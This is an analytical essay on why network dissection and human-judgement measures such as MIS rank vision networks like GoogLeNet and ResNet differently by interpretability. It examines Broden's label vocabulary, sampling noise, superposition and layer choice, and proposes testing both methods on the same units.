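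The human data can't settle the matter because they contain so few units from any one layer. The researchers drew 84 units from ResNet-50, which has more than 100 layers of the kinds they sampled from, so they drew less than one unit per layer on average.

The type of layer may matter as well as its position. The human experiment and the MIS include normalization layers, which score slightly below convolutional layers, while the architecture ranking from dissection uses one convolutional layer per network. The MIS for the last layers of GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 would show how much the choice of layer matters.

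### Broden's vocabulary

A unit can't count as a detector if Broden has no label for what it detects. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of several claims about concepts in networks, points out that only about a quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts match any unit, which would be roughly 300. It adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off of 0.04.

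These figures show how selective the count is. The units it leaves out may still be easy to understand, since many could detect something that Broden lacks or labels too broadly. Lacking a unit for most of the words on the list isn't a fault in a network either, because it has no obvious need for a unit that detects, say, one particular kind of room.

Broden's vocabulary probably favours networks trained on Places, because most of its object and scene labels come from ADE, whose images show whole scenes, as those in Places do. If the vocabulary also named ImageNet's many animal species, the lead of Places over ImageNet should shrink or even reverse. Neither dissection paper repeats the comparison with a different vocabulary.

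The vocabulary is a less plausible explanation for ResNet's lead over GoogLeNet. The researchers used Broden for every network and compared networks trained on the same data. A bias towards scenes would help both architectures when they were trained on Places and hurt both when they were trained on ImageNet. If ResNet's units are more specialised than GoogLeNet's, Broden's broad labels would undercount ResNet's detectors, and its lead should be larger than reported.

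The vocabulary could still matter if deeper networks learn more of the things that Broden names. Network dissection credits a unit that detects buses but not an equally clear unit that detects the corner of a room. To test this, one could dissect both networks with several vocabularies and see whether the order stays the same. The order is stable when the IoU cut-off changes, but that doesn't answer the question, because a lower cut-off adds no new words.

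The vocabulary is therefore a good explanation for the ranking of training sets, but a weaker one for the ranking of architectures. The human experiment and the MIS provide no comparable ranking of Places against ImageNet, because all their models were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### Small differences and few units

The rankings may disagree less than they appear to. GoogLeNet's lead in the human experiment was mostly much smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. In the invented example, the two layers were only 1.1 points apart, although one had three times as many concepts. Reducing the human experiment's margin of error from about 4.5 points to 1.1 would take about 1,400 units per layer, far more than layer A has.

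A second estimate of the noise comes from another pilot, in which Colin and colleagues collected people's judgements of 80 DINOv2 units and repeatedly recalculated the average from smaller samples of them.

| Units in the sample | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 0.6 points |

They conclude that 60 units already come close to the full result for 80. That is true, but any sample of 60 contains three quarters of the 80, so it can hardly differ much from them. The comparison makes the average look more precise than it is, because it doesn't show how far the 80 might be from all of the model's units.

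The table's figures for 10 and 30 units match what drawing without replacement would produce if unit scores had a standard deviation of about 9.8 points. The average of 80 random units would then have a standard deviation of 9.8 / √80, or 1.1 points, nearly twice what the table gives for 60. The margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 3 points. The margin for the nine-model study may differ, since the models and possibly the task weren't the same, but most of the gaps between those nine models fall within a margin of 3 to 4.5 points.

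The human scores don't clearly contradict the dissection ranking. Given these scores, ResNet-50 could be slightly easier to understand than GoogLeNet, equally easy, or slightly harder. But the scores do rule out the idea that having many more detectors makes a network's average unit much easier to understand.

Chance in the selection of units is a poor explanation for the MIS ranking, because the ranking covers every unit in the selected layers. GoogLeNet's average is 0.034 above ResNet-50's, and this gap could instead come from the shortcut of ruling out the wrong image. When Colin and colleagues measured how well people do without useful examples of what activates a unit, the results for two models differed by 6.4 points. No one has measured this for GoogLeNet, but a difference of 3.4 points would be enough to account for its lead over ResNet-50.

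### Superposition

Superposition makes a unit's top images look confusing, which lowers its human score. It also makes the unit's active regions overlap poorly with any single label, which lowers its network dissection score. Superposition should therefore hurt a network in both rankings, and it could explain why they differ only if it hurt the network much more in one than in the other.

A wide layer could get a high count from its many clean units but a low average because it has even more mixed ones. Colin and colleagues do link the worst units in the MIS ranking to superposition.

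The clearest examples are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, the four models whose scores vary most between units. These networks use linear layers in place of both convolution and attention, so they provide little evidence about GoogLeNet and ResNet.

Superposition does not easily explain GoogLeNet's score. GoogLeNet is the smallest of the nine models in the human experiment, and the usual argument is that a small network has to pack its features more tightly, so it should have had some of the least interpretable units. It may have learned fewer features, or features that are easier to recognise, but then something other than superposition would account for its score.

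The best evidence that superposition affects rankings comes from the 2024 experiment, in which ResNet-50 led VGG-16 slightly, but only when people judged dictionary features instead of units. The lead was within the margin of error, but its direction matches the ranking by unique detectors, which also places ResNet ahead of VGG.

Sparse autoencoders aren't a neutral fix for the problem, because the result depends on how they are trained. Zimmermann and colleagues trained eight on the same ResNet-50 layer. The average MIS was 0.892 with about 233 features active at a time and 0.922 with 41. That difference of 0.030 is nearly as large as the gap between GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. A ranking by features would need comparable settings for every model, and it isn't obvious what "comparable" means for networks of different widths.

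Testing whether superposition explains the difference would require extracting features from GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, then both dissecting them and showing them to people. If superposition were responsible, the two rankings should agree more closely. The dissection papers predate these extraction methods, and the experiments in which people judged extracted features covered only VGG and ResNet among these four families.

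### Matching a label or telling images apart

The two approaches may also disagree about individual units, since people can often predict a unit's activity even if it matches no label. If this explains why the rankings differ, there should be many units that people understand but dissection labels badly, and perhaps some with good labels that people find confusing.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they had raters judge two labels for the same AlexNet unit, one from a person and one from dissection. These are the results for the 194 units in the last convolutional layer that people had been able to describe.

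| Type of unit | Units | Raters accept the human label | Raters accept dissection's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

Dissection did slightly better than people for scenes but much worse for textures and colours, although people had no trouble describing the texture and colour units. This fits the idea that a network can have many units that are easy to understand and still do poorly in a test based on labels. It also fits the training results, where the MIS was highest at a stage when simple features were probably common.

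The two methods agree better on whole layers. People could describe 49% of the units in the second layer, 64% in the third, 67% in the fourth and 76% in the last. Raters also accepted dissection's labels most often in the last layer. The first layer fits this pattern less well. Raters accepted dissection's labels least often there, but people could describe 59% of its units, more than in the second layer.

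This check doesn't fully test the explanation. Nobody had to predict which new image would activate a unit, and all the units come from one old architecture. The results also leave out the 62 units in the last layer that people couldn't describe. Some of them may have passed the IoU cut-off, and these would be the most interesting cases, since dissection would count them as interpretable and people wouldn't. A unit with a poor label also still counts as a detector, for example if dissection labels it "chequered" and people see windows.

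It is therefore plausible that the methods judge many units differently, but we don't know whether this changes the order of GoogLeNet and ResNet. For the order to change, GoogLeNet would need more units than ResNet that people understand but Broden has no label for, and neither dissection paper tests this.

### Does dissection confuse concepts with interpretability?

Colin and colleagues criticize network dissection more generally, writing that it "conflates concept alignment with interpretability" and that their own results show the two don't necessarily coincide.

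The cited results measure how closely the similarities each model computes between images match people's similarity judgements, which is a property of the whole model. Concept alignment in network dissection is a property of a single unit. It measures how well the unit's active regions overlap with the regions labelled as a concept such as "bus", scored by intersection over union (IoU). A model could match people's similarity judgements perfectly and have no unit that corresponds to a bus, because rotating a layer's activations preserves all the distances between images but destroys most of the layer's concept detectors. The study includes no Broden labels or IoU scores, so it can't show whether people understand the units with high IoU.

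Even if one accepts similarity judgements as a rough substitute, the evidence is mixed. Agreement with people about fine details didn't predict interpretability. On Levels, one of the two datasets used to test this, the correlations with the three measures of interpretability were 0.20, 0.26 and −0.06. But agreement about broad categories correlated strongly with interpretability. Broden's labels are also mostly categories, such as "dog" and "kitchen", so this result gives some support to the idea behind network dissection.

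It's also debatable whether "conflates" is the right word. Zhou and colleagues explicitly define interpretability as the degree of alignment with concepts that people can interpret, which is a narrow definition.

The criticism is fairer when applied to how the two dissection papers use the score. Both call the IoU an objective score for interpretability that researchers can compare across networks. The overlap it measures is comparable across networks, but using it to compare how well people would understand the units assumes that overlap and understanding are related in the same way in every network, and the human check covered only AlexNet.

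Two other findings support the criticism better than the similarity judgements do. The texture units in AlexNet show that people can understand units for which dissection has no good label. La Rosa and Gilpin found the opposite error in a network trained only on birds, where dissection labelled a unit "pool table" with a high IoU, but the label was of little use.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the separate objection that an overlap doesn't show what a unit does in the network. A unit may be active on dogs without the network using it to recognise dogs. The later experiments in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off units answer this in part, at least for the scene network they studied. The objection applies equally to the forced-choice task and the MIS, since people can learn to predict a unit's activity without knowing whether it affects the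 output. It is a reason to be careful with all of these rankings, but it doesn't help explain why they differ.

### A test on the same units

Most of these explanations remain unresolved because researchers have applied the two approaches to different units. A brief search found no study that applies both network dissection and a forced-choice test with people to the same units. The studies that reuse the human data from the nine-model experiment, such as the MIS paper and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compare those data with measures of image similarity, which do not use concept labels.

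Such a study would be fairly easy with IMI, the public dataset from that experiment, and would need no new participants. Seven of the dataset's nine models aren't vision transformers and have ordinary activation maps, which gives at least 588 units with about 30 answers each. A researcher could run the Broden images through these models, find each unit's best IoU, and compare it with the unit's human score. Using the IoU itself would be better than using the cut-off of 0.04, since many of the units come from early and middle layers, where good matches may be rare.

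The human scores are noisy, so even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only about 0.82. If the IoU came close to that, the two approaches would agree about individual units, and the rankings would have to differ because of how researchers count units or which layers they choose. If the correlation were low, the measures themselves would explain a large part of the difference in rankings. Units with a high IoU and a low human score would then show which labels are misleading, and units with a low IoU and a high human score would show what Broden lacks.

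A second step could separate the effect of counting units from the effect of layer choice by applying dissection and the MIS to every unit in the last convolutional layers of GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, then reporting a count and an average for each measure. If GoogLeNet had the highest average MIS in these layers too, the choice of layer couldn't explain its lead. If ResNet-152 had the most units above some fixed MIS but a lower average than GoogLeNet, the count and the average would rank the two networks differently, as they do the two invented layers.
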